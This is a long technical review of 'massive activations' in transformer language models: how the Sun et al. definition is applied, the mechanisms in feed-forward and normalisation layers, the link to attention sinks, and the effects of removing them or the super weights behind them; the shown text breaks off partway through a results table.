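# Do transformers need massive activations? Their bearing on stability, interpretability and optimisation

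## What massive activations are and what it would mean to need them

A massive activation is a single number inside a neural network that is thousands of times larger than the numbers around it. Mingjie Sun and colleagues introduced the term in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), which found such numbers in a wide range of language models, often fewer than ten among tens of millions. The models were transformers, the design behind nearly all current large language models. Researchers have since argued about whether transformers need these numbers, partly because different papers use "need" to mean different things. The question is still open. In November 2026, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues wrote in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that the reasons for massive activations "are not yet well understood".

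### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the token's hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, the list has 4,096 entries. Each entry is called an activation, and its position in the list is called a feature dimension, or channel.

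The hidden states pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to the hidden state rather than overwriting it, which is why the hidden state is also called the "residual stream". A large number that an early layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer adds its opposite.

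Attention uses several heads in parallel. Each head scores a token against itself and all earlier tokens, and a function called softmax turns those scores into positive weights that add up to one. The weights determine how much the head takes from each token. They must add up to one even when no earlier token is useful, so the unneeded weight still has to go to some token. The first token is a natural place for it, since it is the only one that every token can attend to.

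Before a block uses a hidden state $h$ with $d$ entries, an operation called RMSNorm divides it by its root-mean-square size:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

In practice, RMSNorm also multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. Most current models are "pre-norm", meaning they normalise each block's input but add its output to the residual stream unchanged. A block $F$ updates $h$ to $h + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h))$, which doesn't limit how large an entry of $h$ can become.

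If a hidden state has 4,096 entries, all about 0.2 in magnitude, RMSNorm scales each to a magnitude of about 1. If one entry is changed to 2,600, the root mean square rises to about 41, so RMSNorm scales that entry to about 64 and the others to about 0.005. The other 4,095 entries are then about 200 times smaller than they would be without the large one. Many theories about massive activations start from this effect.

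### The definition and where it stops working

Mingjie Sun and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden state. By "hidden state" they mean the activations of all tokens at one layer, taken together. They rightly call this definition "loose but broad".

In the paper's LLaMA2-7B example, the block holds about 40,000 numbers with a median of 0.2. The four largest are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, all more than 2,000 times the median. The fifth, 157, passes the test of 100 but is only about 785 times the median, and the paper counts four massive activations. The tenth largest is 46.

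The boundary is sharper in some models than in others. In LLaMA2-13B the largest values are 1,264, 781 and 51, so the first two are clearly massive. In Mixtral-8x7B, where the median is 0.3, the values fall more gradually, from 7,100 through 1,015, 468 and 303 to 183 in tenth place, so deciding which ones are "around 1,000" times the median is a judgement call.

Massive activations are more regular in location than in size. LLaMA2-7B's four are in two feature dimensions, 1415 and 2533, at two tokens: the first token of the text, and the first full stop or line break. A text with neither of those marks has only two massive activations. In this model, massive activations appear in the output of layer 2, keep nearly the same values up to layer 30, and then fade. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token, whatever the word, while Mixtral also has them at further delimiters and at words like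 "and" and "of". Shangwen Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, call the affected positions spike tokens and the affected dimensions spike channels. Mingjie Sun and colleagues also found massive activations in some image transformers, and Fahradyan and colleagues report them in networks that are not transformers, including the image classifier ResNet18.

Not every language model has massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, applied the same definition to many models and found none in OLMo-2-7B, although an earlier OLMo model of the same size had them.

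Small models raise a different problem, because their largest activations can fall below the definition's thresholds. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, studied Pythia, a family of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. The largest activation in Pythia-14M is only 83 times the median, and its absolute size is well below 100. The ratio is 2,350 in Pythia-1.4B and 3,200 in Pythia-12B. By the definition, the smallest model has no massive activations, but a plot of its layers shows the same lone spike in a similar place. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues therefore dropped the thresholds and followed the largest activation in each layer.

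Every model has a largest activation, so a definition that always picks one out can't help decide whether a model does without massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) addresses this by measuring isolation, which is the biggest jump between neighbouring entries when one token's entries are sorted by size. A value near 1 means that the largest entry is the top of a continuum, while a high value means that a few entries stand apart. In Pythia-410m, isolation starts near 1 and reaches about 17 by the end of training, so whether a model has a distinct group of huge entries can depend on when in training it is measured.

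The ratio to the median has a further trap in it, which is that both numbers move. Suppose an entry falls from 200 to 150 while the median falls from 1 to 0.5. The entry has shrunk by a quarter, and its ratio has gone up from 200 to 300. McClendon and colleagues saw exactly this in a 51-million-parameter model that they trained for 40,000 steps. In one layer the ratio climbed steadily to about 400, while the activation itself peaked near step 20,000 and then declined. Someone who had plotted only the ratio would have reported growth. (They also took the median over the spike token alone rather than over all tokens, so their ratios and Mingjie Sun's are not directly comparable.)

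Basing the threshold on the mean instead of the median is no simpler, because larger outliers raise the mean and therefore the threshold they must exceed. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at 1,000 times the mean magnitude. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the four massive activations alone add about 0.14 to that mean, while the median is only 0.2.

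### Attention sinks, outlier features and residual sinks

Three other phenomena often appear in the same papers, sometimes under the same name.

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and attributed sinks to softmax having to put surplus attention somewhere. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink at the first token if that token receives more than 0.3 of the head's attention on average. About 92% of the heads in LLaMA2-7B meet this criterion. Attention sinks are defined by attention weights, whereas massive activations occur in the residual stream, but the two tend to appear at the same tokens. An and colleagues found an overlap of about 95% between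 the positions of their activation outliers and those of their attention outliers. However, Gu and colleagues also found attention sinks in Pythia-14M, whose largest activation is only 83 times the median. Pythia-14M therefore has sinks without massive activations under the strict definition, but has both under the relaxed one.

Outlier features were identified before massive activations. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) came across them while trying to run models in 8-bit arithmetic, and described them in *LLM.int8()*. They counted a feature dimension as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. In large models, about 75% of positions were affected. An outlier feature is therefore a whole dimension that is fairly large at most token positions, whereas a massive activation is a single enormous entry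 at one token. Mingjie Sun and colleagues checked whether the two coincide, and found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of them in a dimension that held a massive activation.

McClendon and colleagues cite the 8-bit work by Dettmers and colleagues among their evidence that massive activations are the main obstacle to low-precision arithmetic, but that work measured outlier features rather than massive activations.

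"Residual sink" is a newer name for much the same thing as an outlier feature. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, use it for a dimension that stays large across most tokens. The name reflects the hypothesis that such a dimension serves to shrink all the others when RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, much as an attention sink reduces the softmax weight left for other tokens. The paper's survey of four models shows that massive activations, attention sinks and residual sinks do not always occur together.

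| Model | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Residual sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Qwen3-Next | weak | none (largest value 38.5) | yes |
| GPT-OSS | none on real tokens | none | yes |

The clean separation between massive activations and residual sinks that Mingjie Sun and colleagues saw in LLaMA2 does not hold in every model. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, dimension 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also unusually large at most other tokens, so it holds both.

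### Three meanings of "need"

Mingjie Sun and colleagues call massive activations "indispensable". Qiu and colleagues, in their subtitle, call the rescaling that outliers cause "Essential for Transformer Training". Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that either massive activations or attention sinks can be removed without harming language modelling. Some of this is a real contradiction, but much of it arises because the groups addressed different questions. There are three such questions, and a "yes" to one doesn't imply a "yes" to the others.

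To find out whether a trained model fails without its massive activations, researchers change them as the model runs and measure the damage. They usually measure perplexity, which is higher the worse the model predicts text. Zeroing removes the activations, and in LLaMA2-7B zeroing four of them is enough to make the model fail. Mean replacement sets them to their average value over many texts, which tests whether the model depends on how they vary from one text to the next. Changing any activations might do damage, so the test also needs a control. Mingjie Sun and colleagues zeroed an equal number of median-sized activations, and Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed random ones.

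Tests on a finished model can't settle whether training must produce massive activations, because training has already fitted all the other weights to their presence. A model may fail when they are removed even though it could have been trained without them. Finding out requires training a model from scratch with a change that prevents massive activations, then comparing it with an otherwise identical model. Shangwen Sun and colleagues did this with a seven-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of text, altering one group of settings at a time. A survey already shows that massive activations are not inevitable, since OLMo-2-7B works without them. But comparing only final quality can miss instability, so the comparison also has to record whether training diverged and at which learning rates (the learning rate is the size of the steps in which training changes the weights).

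The question is ambiguous because a design may remove massive activations by supplying a substitute. GPT-OSS, for example, has a learned parameter in each head that can take up surplus attention, so no real token has to. If models train well with such a substitute and badly without one, then training needs the function that massive activations serve, and they are only one way to provide it. Whether that counts as "needing massive activations" is partly a matter of definition, but the difference between needing the function and needing the activations matters a great deal to an engineer choosing a design.

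Massive activations could matter to people who train, compress or study models even if they turned out to be an accident with no function. Owen and colleagues point to Gemma-3, a family of Google models whose largest activations exceed about 65,500, the most that the 16-bit number format float16 can hold, and so become infinite in that format. Experiments can measure the problems that massive activations cause. For compression, one can store a model in fewer bits, measure how much quality it loses, and compare that with the loss in a matched model without massive activations. For the study of hidden states, one can compute how similar two of them are with and without the spike channels and see whether the result changes.

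## How a trained model produces massive activations and uses them in attention

One or two early blocks add a massive activation to the residual stream, where it stays through most of the layers before disappearing near the end. While it is there, normalisation turns the hidden state of its token into almost the same vector whatever the token was, and many attention heads use that token as a sink. Researchers traced these steps in trained models, so their results don't establish whether training needs massive activations.

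### The path through depth

Shangwen Sun and colleagues tracked the largest hidden-state entries through LLaMA2-7B's 64 blocks. Each of the model's 32 layers has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Before block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2, the first token's entries are about as large as any other token's. Block 4 then outputs values in the hundreds or thousands in the spike channels, and the residual connection adds them to the hidden state. Later blocks typically change those channels by a hundredth to a thousandth of the massive activation's size. Block 62, the feed-forward block of layer 31, then outputs values about as large as the massive activation but opposite in sign, which returns the entries to the ordinary range.

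The long middle stretch follows from how the residual stream works. If $h_1$ is the token's embedding (the vector that the model starts from) and $F_j$ is block $j$, then the hidden state after block $i$ is

$$h_{i+1} = h_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_j))$$

Nothing in this sum shrinks the older terms, which is why block 4's large values last until block 62.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in other models:

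| Model | Number of blocks | Blocks that add the massive activations | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Every block that adds massive activations is a feed-forward block, but their cancellation is less uniform. Qwen2.5-14B cancels them over four blocks, and Qwen3-14B cancels them in an attention block.

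The formula suggests why a model would cancel the massive activations before the last step, which normalises the final hidden state and uses it to predict the next token. If they were still there, normalisation would shrink everything else to almost nothing, and the model would predict nearly the same second word after any first word. The token's ordinary entries remain in the sum throughout, so they regain their normal influence once the large ones are gone.

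### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

Normalisation limits the size of a block's input, so the block itself has to turn moderate numbers into thousands. A feed-forward block in these models has three weight matrices. It multiplies its normalised input $x$ by two of them, passes one result through a function called SiLU, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and uses the third matrix to return to the dimensions of the hidden state:

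$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

SiLU returns $z/(1+e^{-z})$ for an input $z$, which is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues observed that in LLaMA2-7B, SiLU leaves the vector it receives from a spike token nearly unchanged in direction and length. If one therefore drops SiLU from the formula, each intermediate entry becomes the product of two dot products. Write $g_i$ and $u_i$ for row $i$ of the gate and up matrices, and $w_{ki}$ for the entry of the down matrix that links intermediate entry $i$ to output dimension $k$. Then

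$$F(x)_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x) = x^\top U_k\, x, \qquad U_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

The output is quadratic in the input, so doubling $x$ quadruples it. Averaging $U_k$ with its transpose gives a symmetric matrix $S_k$ and leaves the output the same. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and multiplies each by its own factor, the eigenvalue. For most output dimensions no eigenvalue stands out. For the spike channels, one eigenvalue $\lambda_\star$ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so only its direction $s_\star$ matters:

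$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_\star\,(s_\star \cdot x)^2$$

The direction $s_\star$ has length 1. RMSNorm gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt d$, if its learned weights are counted as part of the matrices that follow. The dot product is therefore $\sqrt d\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, and squaring it gives

$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_\star\, d\cos^2\theta$$

Shangwen Sun and colleagues print this last step as $\lambda_\star\sqrt d\cos\theta$, but this mistakenly drops the square from the line before, and the result should be $\lambda_\star d\cos^2\theta$. With 4,096 dimensions and a cosine of 0.5, the printed formula gives $32\lambda_\star$ and the correct one gives $1{,}024\lambda_\star$. A vector pointing in a random direction has a cosine of around 1/64 with $s_\star$ and produces about $\lambda_\star$, while a perfectly aligned one produces $4{,}096\lambda_\star$.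 The same weights can therefore have little effect on most tokens and a very large effect on a few.

The spike channels of a model share nearly the same $s_\star$, so they all spike together and in fixed proportions. At any angle, the ratio of two spike channels is the ratio of their eigenvalues, and the sign of each eigenvalue sets the sign of the activation. Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured LLaMA2-7B's two largest activations over 100 texts and got averages of about 2,557 and −1,507.

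Massive activations arise because, for the spike channels, the down matrix has a few abnormally large entries and the gate and up rows that feed those entries are almost parallel. In LLaMA2-7B, unusually large matrices $U_k$ occur only in the blocks that add or cancel massive activations.

### A single channel and a single layer

Dropping SiLU works for LLaMA2-7B but not for models in general. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the vectors before and after SiLU for first tokens in six models. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1. They are 0.97 and 0.81 for LLaMA2-7B, 0.30 and 0.12 for QwQ-32B, and 0.23 and 0.16 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Shangwen Sun and colleagues had said that other models differ in the details, but these differences are too big to ignore.

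Mao and colleagues instead examined the input to the feed-forward block in layer 2 of LLaMA-3.2-1B, after feeding the model random tokens. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and less than 2 in every other channel. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in that channel. Mao and colleagues call channel 894 the "massive activation gating channel".

To test this, researchers gave the block random vectors with a few very large entries. The output had massive activations when they moved the largest entry to channel 894, but not when they moved it to channel 0 or 1742.

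They also proved what any block of this kind does when one input channel $i$ has a very large positive value $x_i$ and the others stay fixed. The output approaches

$$x_i^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j$$

where $\omega_j$ is column $j$ of the down matrix, scaled to length 1. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ is the product of that column's original length and the two weights that connect channel $i$ to intermediate entry $j$ in the gate and up matrices. It is zero if the gate weight is negative, because SiLU then returns almost nothing. For channel 894, a single column accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients. That column has a few huge entries in the spike channels, so the output has them too.

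Under this result, the growth is still quadratic as long as SiLU passes the few intermediate entries that produce the spike, even if it sets thousands of others to zero. The result also explains why the sign of the input matters. The channel has to be strongly positive in three of the six models, including LLaMA2-7B (channel 310), and strongly negative in the other three.

The block's input is large in that channel partly because of RMSNorm, whose learned weights scale some dimensions more than others. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the RMSNorm before layer 7's feed-forward block gives the first token a much larger output than other tokens, because that token's hidden state is concentrated in dimensions with large learned weights. They call layer 7 the model's "Massive Emergence Layer" and found such a layer in all ten models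 they list.

Removing the RMSNorm in front of the layer's feed-forward block made the massive activation much smaller but did not eliminate it. Without the feed-forward block, the first token's values still rose in the middle layers and then faded. The layer is therefore the main source of the massive activation, but other layers can produce a weaker version.

Tracing massive activations to a single layer is also a little too simple. For Qwen3-8B, Shi and colleagues name layer 7, which matches block 14 in Shangwen Sun and colleagues' count. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shi and colleagues name layer 4, while Shangwen Sun and colleagues list blocks in both layer 4 and layer 5. The disagreement is wider for Llama-3.1-8B. Shi and colleagues name layer 6, while Mao and colleagues put the source in the second layer of a DeepSeek model built on Llama-3.1-8B. Shi's and Mao's groups use different criteria for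 when an activation has become massive, and in Llama-3.1 the first token's values keep growing after the first jump.

### Why almost any token spikes when it comes first

Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested every vocabulary token in first position in seven models. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens produced massive activations there. Across the models, the share ranged from 98.40% in the two Qwen2.5 models to 99.93% in the two Qwen3 models. The same tokens rarely produce them later in a text, so massive activations depend on position rather than on the token itself. Most of the tokens that did not produce them in first position are rare characters from scripts with little training text, and their embeddings have barely moved from their random starting values.

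The first token differs from all others in that it can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is 1 in every head, whatever the scores are. Each head therefore passes on the token's own value vector, and the attention block as a whole reduces to one fixed matrix:

$$F_{\text{attn}}(x) = \sum_{h} W_O^{(h)\top} W_V^{(h)\top} x = W_{VO}^\top\, x$$

Here $W_V^{(h)}$ produces the values in head $h$, and $W_O^{(h)}$ maps that head's result back to the hidden state. The matrix $W_{VO}$ is the same for every text. According to Shangwen Sun and colleagues, it pushes the first token towards the trigger direction $s_\star$, and the feed-forward block then produces the massive activation.

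The fixed matrix can't be the whole explanation. Suppose it pushes every token towards $s_\star$, and all heads at a later position spread their attention over earlier tokens in the same way. The attention output there would be an average of vectors that all point partly towards $s_\star$, so it would too, and later tokens would also spike. They don't, so either the heads must attend to different tokens, which weakens their combined push, or the feed-forward block of layer 1 must help separate the first token from the rest.

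The account of delimiters fits the first possibility. The embeddings of full stops and line breaks are nearly parallel to the learned weights of the early RMSNorm layers, so these tokens come out of normalisation unusually large. In several heads, the delimiter then attends mostly to itself. This puts it in almost the same situation as a first token, and it follows the same route to $s_\star$. This account does not explain why only the first full stop spikes in LLaMA2-7B, even though every full stop starts from the same embedding.

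### How normalisation makes two tokens alike

The spike token passes through RMSNorm before it reaches the next attention block. The four massive activations that Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-7B (2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477) illustrate the effect. The example assumes that the first two are at the first token and the other two at the full stop. The published ranking doesn't give their positions, but the ratios within the two pairs are nearly equal (2,622/1,547 is 1.69 and 802/477 is 1.68), as they should be if both tokens share one trigger direction. The example also assumes that each token's other 4,094 entries are all 0.2, the median. The figures below are magnitudes and leave out the learned weights.

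| | First token | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Two largest entries before | 2,622 and 1,547 | 802 and 477 |
| Ordinary entry before | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Root mean square | 47.6 | 14.6 |
| Two largest entries after | 55.1 and 32.5 | 55.0 and 32.7 |
| Ordinary entry after | 0.004 | 0.014 |

For the first token, the root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2622^2 + 1547^2 + 4094 \times 0.2^2}{4096}} \approx 47.6$$

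The 4,094 ordinary entries together add only 164 to a sum of more than nine million, so they hardly affect it.

Before normalisation, the first token's spikes are more than three times as large as the full stop's. Afterwards, the spikes match to within about 1%, and the cosine similarity between the two tokens' vectors is above 0.999, whatever signs the ordinary entries have. Those ordinary entries held everything that distinguished one word from another, and normalisation shrinks them to a few thousandths or hundredths.

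This shows why the exact size of a massive activation matters little to the next block. Multiplying both spikes by ten would still give about 55 and 33 after RMSNorm. RMSNorm can't produce an entry above $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ before its learned weights apply, so the block's input stays moderate however large the residual stream becomes.

Measurements on real hidden states agree with the arithmetic. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B varies before block 4 and rises to nearly 1 after it. Mingjie Sun and colleagues saw the same change in Phi-2, which uses an older form of normalisation that also subtracts the mean.

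Shi and colleagues report that the first token's hidden state in Qwen3-4B is nearly constant across tasks, first words, and text lengths from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens. The consistency across first words is the informative part. Text length couldn't affect the hidden state, because the first token can't attend to anything after it.

### From a constant vector to an attention sink

An attention head multiplies each normalised hidden state by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key. Since a spike token's normalised state is almost zero outside the spike channels, its key is a fixed mixture of a few rows of the key matrix. In the LLaMA2-7B example, with $r_a$ and $r_b$ for the two rows and the signs that Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured,

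$$k \approx 55\,r_a - 33\,r_b$$

The mixture is the same for every spike token and every text. LLaMA models then rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, so keys at different positions aren't identical when the model uses them. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the keys of spike tokens usually occupy only one or two of the about 128 dimensions available to a head.

Because the spike token's key is constant, a head whose trained queries point towards that key gives the token a high score whatever the text is about. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that after massive activations appear, scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while scores with a spike token are slightly positive. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a modest gap between them becomes a large gap between attention weights. Suppose 99 ordinary tokens score −5 and one spike token scores 1. The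 ordinary tokens together contribute $99 \times e^{-5} \approx 0.67$ and the spike token contributes $e^{1} \approx 2.72$, so the spike token gets 80% of the attention.

In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the spike tokens from layer 3 onwards, just after the layer that writes the spikes, which fits this account. Only some heads do this, even though every head in a layer receives the same spike vector. Shangwen Sun and colleagues suggest that in the other heads, queries lie closer to the keys of ordinary tokens. Their t-SNE plot compares one head of each kind, but t-SNE preserves neighbours better than distances, so the plot is weak evidence for a claim about distance.

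The value is constant for the same reason as the key, and this affects the output. Mingjie Sun and colleagues split the attention output at token $k$ into two parts:

$$o_k = \underbrace{\sum_{j \in C} a_{kj}\, v_j}_{\text{from spike tokens}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \notin C} a_{kj}\, v_j}_{\text{from all other tokens}}$$

Here $o_k$ is the output, $a_{kj}$ is the attention that token $k$ gives to token $j$ (zero if $j$ comes later), $v_j$ is the value of token $j$, and $C$ is the set of spike tokens. For the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", $C$ contains "Summer" and the first full stop. They found that the first sum was nearly identical for all tokens, and that within a layer it looked much the same for four other short texts. In effect, the model adds a constant vector to each attention output, as an explicit bias term would.

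If all spike tokens have the same value $v_\star$, the first sum equals $v_\star$ times the total attention they receive. Its direction is fixed, but its size can change from token to token. A head that gives 95% of its attention to spike tokens has 5% left for the rest of the text, so a multiple of $v_\star$ replaces most of what the head would otherwise have passed on. Attention to spike tokens can therefore act as a bias when their share is steady, and as a way to reduce what the head passes on from other tokens when their share varies.

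Most of this evidence is observational, but Mao and colleagues intervened on the chain. They overwrote the gating channel of LLaMA-3.2-1B at the first token of each of ten sentences and measured that token's average share of attention in the next layer. With the channel at its natural value of 8.8, the share was 0.89. When they set the channel to −7.5 or below, the massive activations disappeared and the share fell to about 0.46. Part of that remaining share would exist without a sink, because the first token can attend only to itself and other early tokens have few alternatives. In a ten-token sentence with even attention, the first token's share would be 0.29.

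However, the share stayed near 0.89 for every setting down to −2.5. Ordinary tokens have values around zero in this channel and don't spike, so if the channel alone were responsible, setting it to zero should have been enough to prevent the spike. Mao and colleagues indicate that the massive activations persist over this range. If they do, the first token's other entries must help to trigger them, and "controlled by a single channel" is too strong. If the activations vanish sooner, the sink can persist without them, as sinks do in some models.

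### Spikes in models with few softmax layers

Every layer of an ordinary transformer has softmax attention, so it is hard to tell whether massive activations serve attention or simply persist alongside it. Hybrid models help separate these possibilities because only some of their layers use full softmax attention. Most use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies five kinds of linear attention in 24-layer models where every 24th, 12th, 6th or 3rd layer uses full attention. It tracks the largest entry at the main sink token rather than using a fixed threshold.

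That entry peaks just before each full-attention layer. In one 1.3-billion-parameter model with full attention at every 12th layer, layer 11 writes the large value. Layer 12 then uses the token as a sink and cancels most of the value with an update of opposite sign. This sequence takes two layers, compared with nearly 60 blocks in LLaMA2-7B.

Across the models with full attention at every 12th layer, the sink token's peak was in the expected layer in at least 99.4% of cases, compared with 9.1% for a layer chosen at random. But tokens that aren't sinks often peak there too, in up to 93% of cases, so the height of the peak distinguishes sink tokens better than its location. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model that uses Gated DeltaNet, one of the five kinds of linear attention, the sink token's peak is about eight times its highest earlier value in the same stretch of layers, compared with about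 1.2 times for other tokens.

With more full-attention layers, the massive activation stays larger between peaks. Su and colleagues measured its average size between two peaks as a share of the lower peak. In the same Gated DeltaNet model, this share is 18% with full attention at every 12th layer, 27% at every 6th and 78% at every 3rd. The long plateau in ordinary transformers looks like the limit of this trend, since every layer uses softmax attention and there is no gap in which to cancel the spike.

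Su and colleagues also trained 340-million-parameter models with a single full-attention layer, placed early, in the middle or late. The spike moved with the layer. Because only the layer's position changed, this is better evidence that massive activations serve softmax attention than their coincidence with sinks in finished models. The pattern recurs in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear. The explanation of the plateaus is less certain. For an isolated spike, Su and colleagues traced a single entry from writing to cancellation, but for plateaus they followed whichever entry was dominant at each layer, and they describe the result only as "consistent with delayed cancellation".

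## The view that finished models depend on them, tested by removal

If attention heads rely on spike tokens, a finished model should perform worse when the spikes are removed. Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested this in 2024, and their result is still the best evidence that trained models depend on massive activations. When other researchers repeated the test on more models, removing the spikes had little effect on about half of them. Both outcomes are hard to interpret because zeroing a huge entry changes the whole vector around it, and some models may restore what the test removed.

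### Zeroing four numbers

Mingjie Sun and colleagues ran LLaMA2-7B up to layer 2, where its massive activations first appear, then changed those activations and let the rest of the model run as usual. They did the same at layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B. They then measured perplexity on three collections of text and average accuracy on five question-answering tests. The perplexities below are for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

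| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Guessing would average about 40% across these tests, since three offer two answers and the other two usually offer four. Zeroing four numbers in one model and two in the other therefore left both doing no better than guessing.

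Perplexity is infinite only if the model gives zero probability to a token that does occur, or if the arithmetic overflows. Overflow is the likelier explanation for the infinite result, because Owen and colleagues got 8,115 when they repeated the test on LLaMA2-7B, though the model is useless at either value.

The control with median-sized activations caused no drop in performance. Mingjie Sun and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Zeroing its two largest activations at layer 13 caused a significant drop in accuracy on ImageNet photographs, while replacing them with their mean values made almost no difference.

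In a related experiment, Mingjie Sun and colleagues used DINOv2-reg, a family of image models with extra blank tokens called registers. In the largest version, the massive activations sit in one of the registers. The researchers replaced the entire state of every register, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy stayed at 87.0% in the largest version and changed by at most 0.2 points in the three smaller ones.

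Massive activations carry almost no information about the particular text or image, since replacing them with their mean does little harm. The rest of the model still depends on that constant value, and fails when the activations are set to zero. Mingjie Sun and colleagues therefore call them "fixed but important biases", where a bias is a number that a network adds whatever its input.

### Removing the weights behind them

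Removing a single weight can break a model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) zeroed one entry of the down matrix in an early feed-forward block of Llama-7B, the predecessor of LLaMA2-7B. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.11% to 35.14%, and WikiText perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights instead, some of them larger than this one, left accuracy at 69.22% and perplexity at 6.08.

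They call such an entry a super weight, and found between one and six in each model they list. The super weight writes to dimension 2533 in LLaMA2-7B and dimension 4743 in LLaMA2-13B, both spike channels. Removing the super weight from Llama-7B shifts probability towards common filler tokens. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81.4% probability, while the altered model ranks "the" first, at 9.0%.

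Losing the massive activation accounts for only part of the damage from removing a super weight. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight and then restored the massive activation, average accuracy rose to about 50%, recovering 42% of the loss, but perplexity was still 721. A super weight acts on every token, so removing it also changes tokens that have no massive activation.

Even the 42% may be too high. Two of the seven restored scores, for the tests HellaSwag and WinoGrande, match the intact model's to two decimal places, which is strange for a model whose perplexity is still 127 times too high. If those two are copying errors, the other five give a recovery of about 31%.

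It is also unclear why removing the super weight does so much harm, since the massive activation shrinks by 75% but doesn't disappear, and RMSNorm makes the next block fairly insensitive to a spike's size. One possible answer, which Yu and colleagues do not discuss, is that a super weight feeds only one spike channel. In the LLaMA2-7B example, cutting one spike from 2,622 to 656 and leaving the other at 1,547 changes their normalised values from 55 and 33 to 25 and 59. The next block then receives a vector pointing in a different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the original.

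*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports a replication on ten models, which confirmed the effect in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B but found that zeroing the largest weights does not break every modern model. This doesn't contradict the original finding, because Yu and colleagues had already shown that size alone doesn't identify a super weight. They locate it by the activation spike it creates.

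In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) removed a different part of the same mechanism. They fed the model its start marker, a special token that many models expect at the beginning of a text, and found the feed-forward block that produces the massive activation. They picked the five largest of that block's intermediate entries. The "massive weights" are the rows of the gate and up matrices that produce those entries, about 0.0005% of the weights in Llama-3-8B. They zeroed these rows in one experiment and all the other rows of the same two matrices in another.

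| Model | Intact accuracy | Five massive rows zeroed | All other rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
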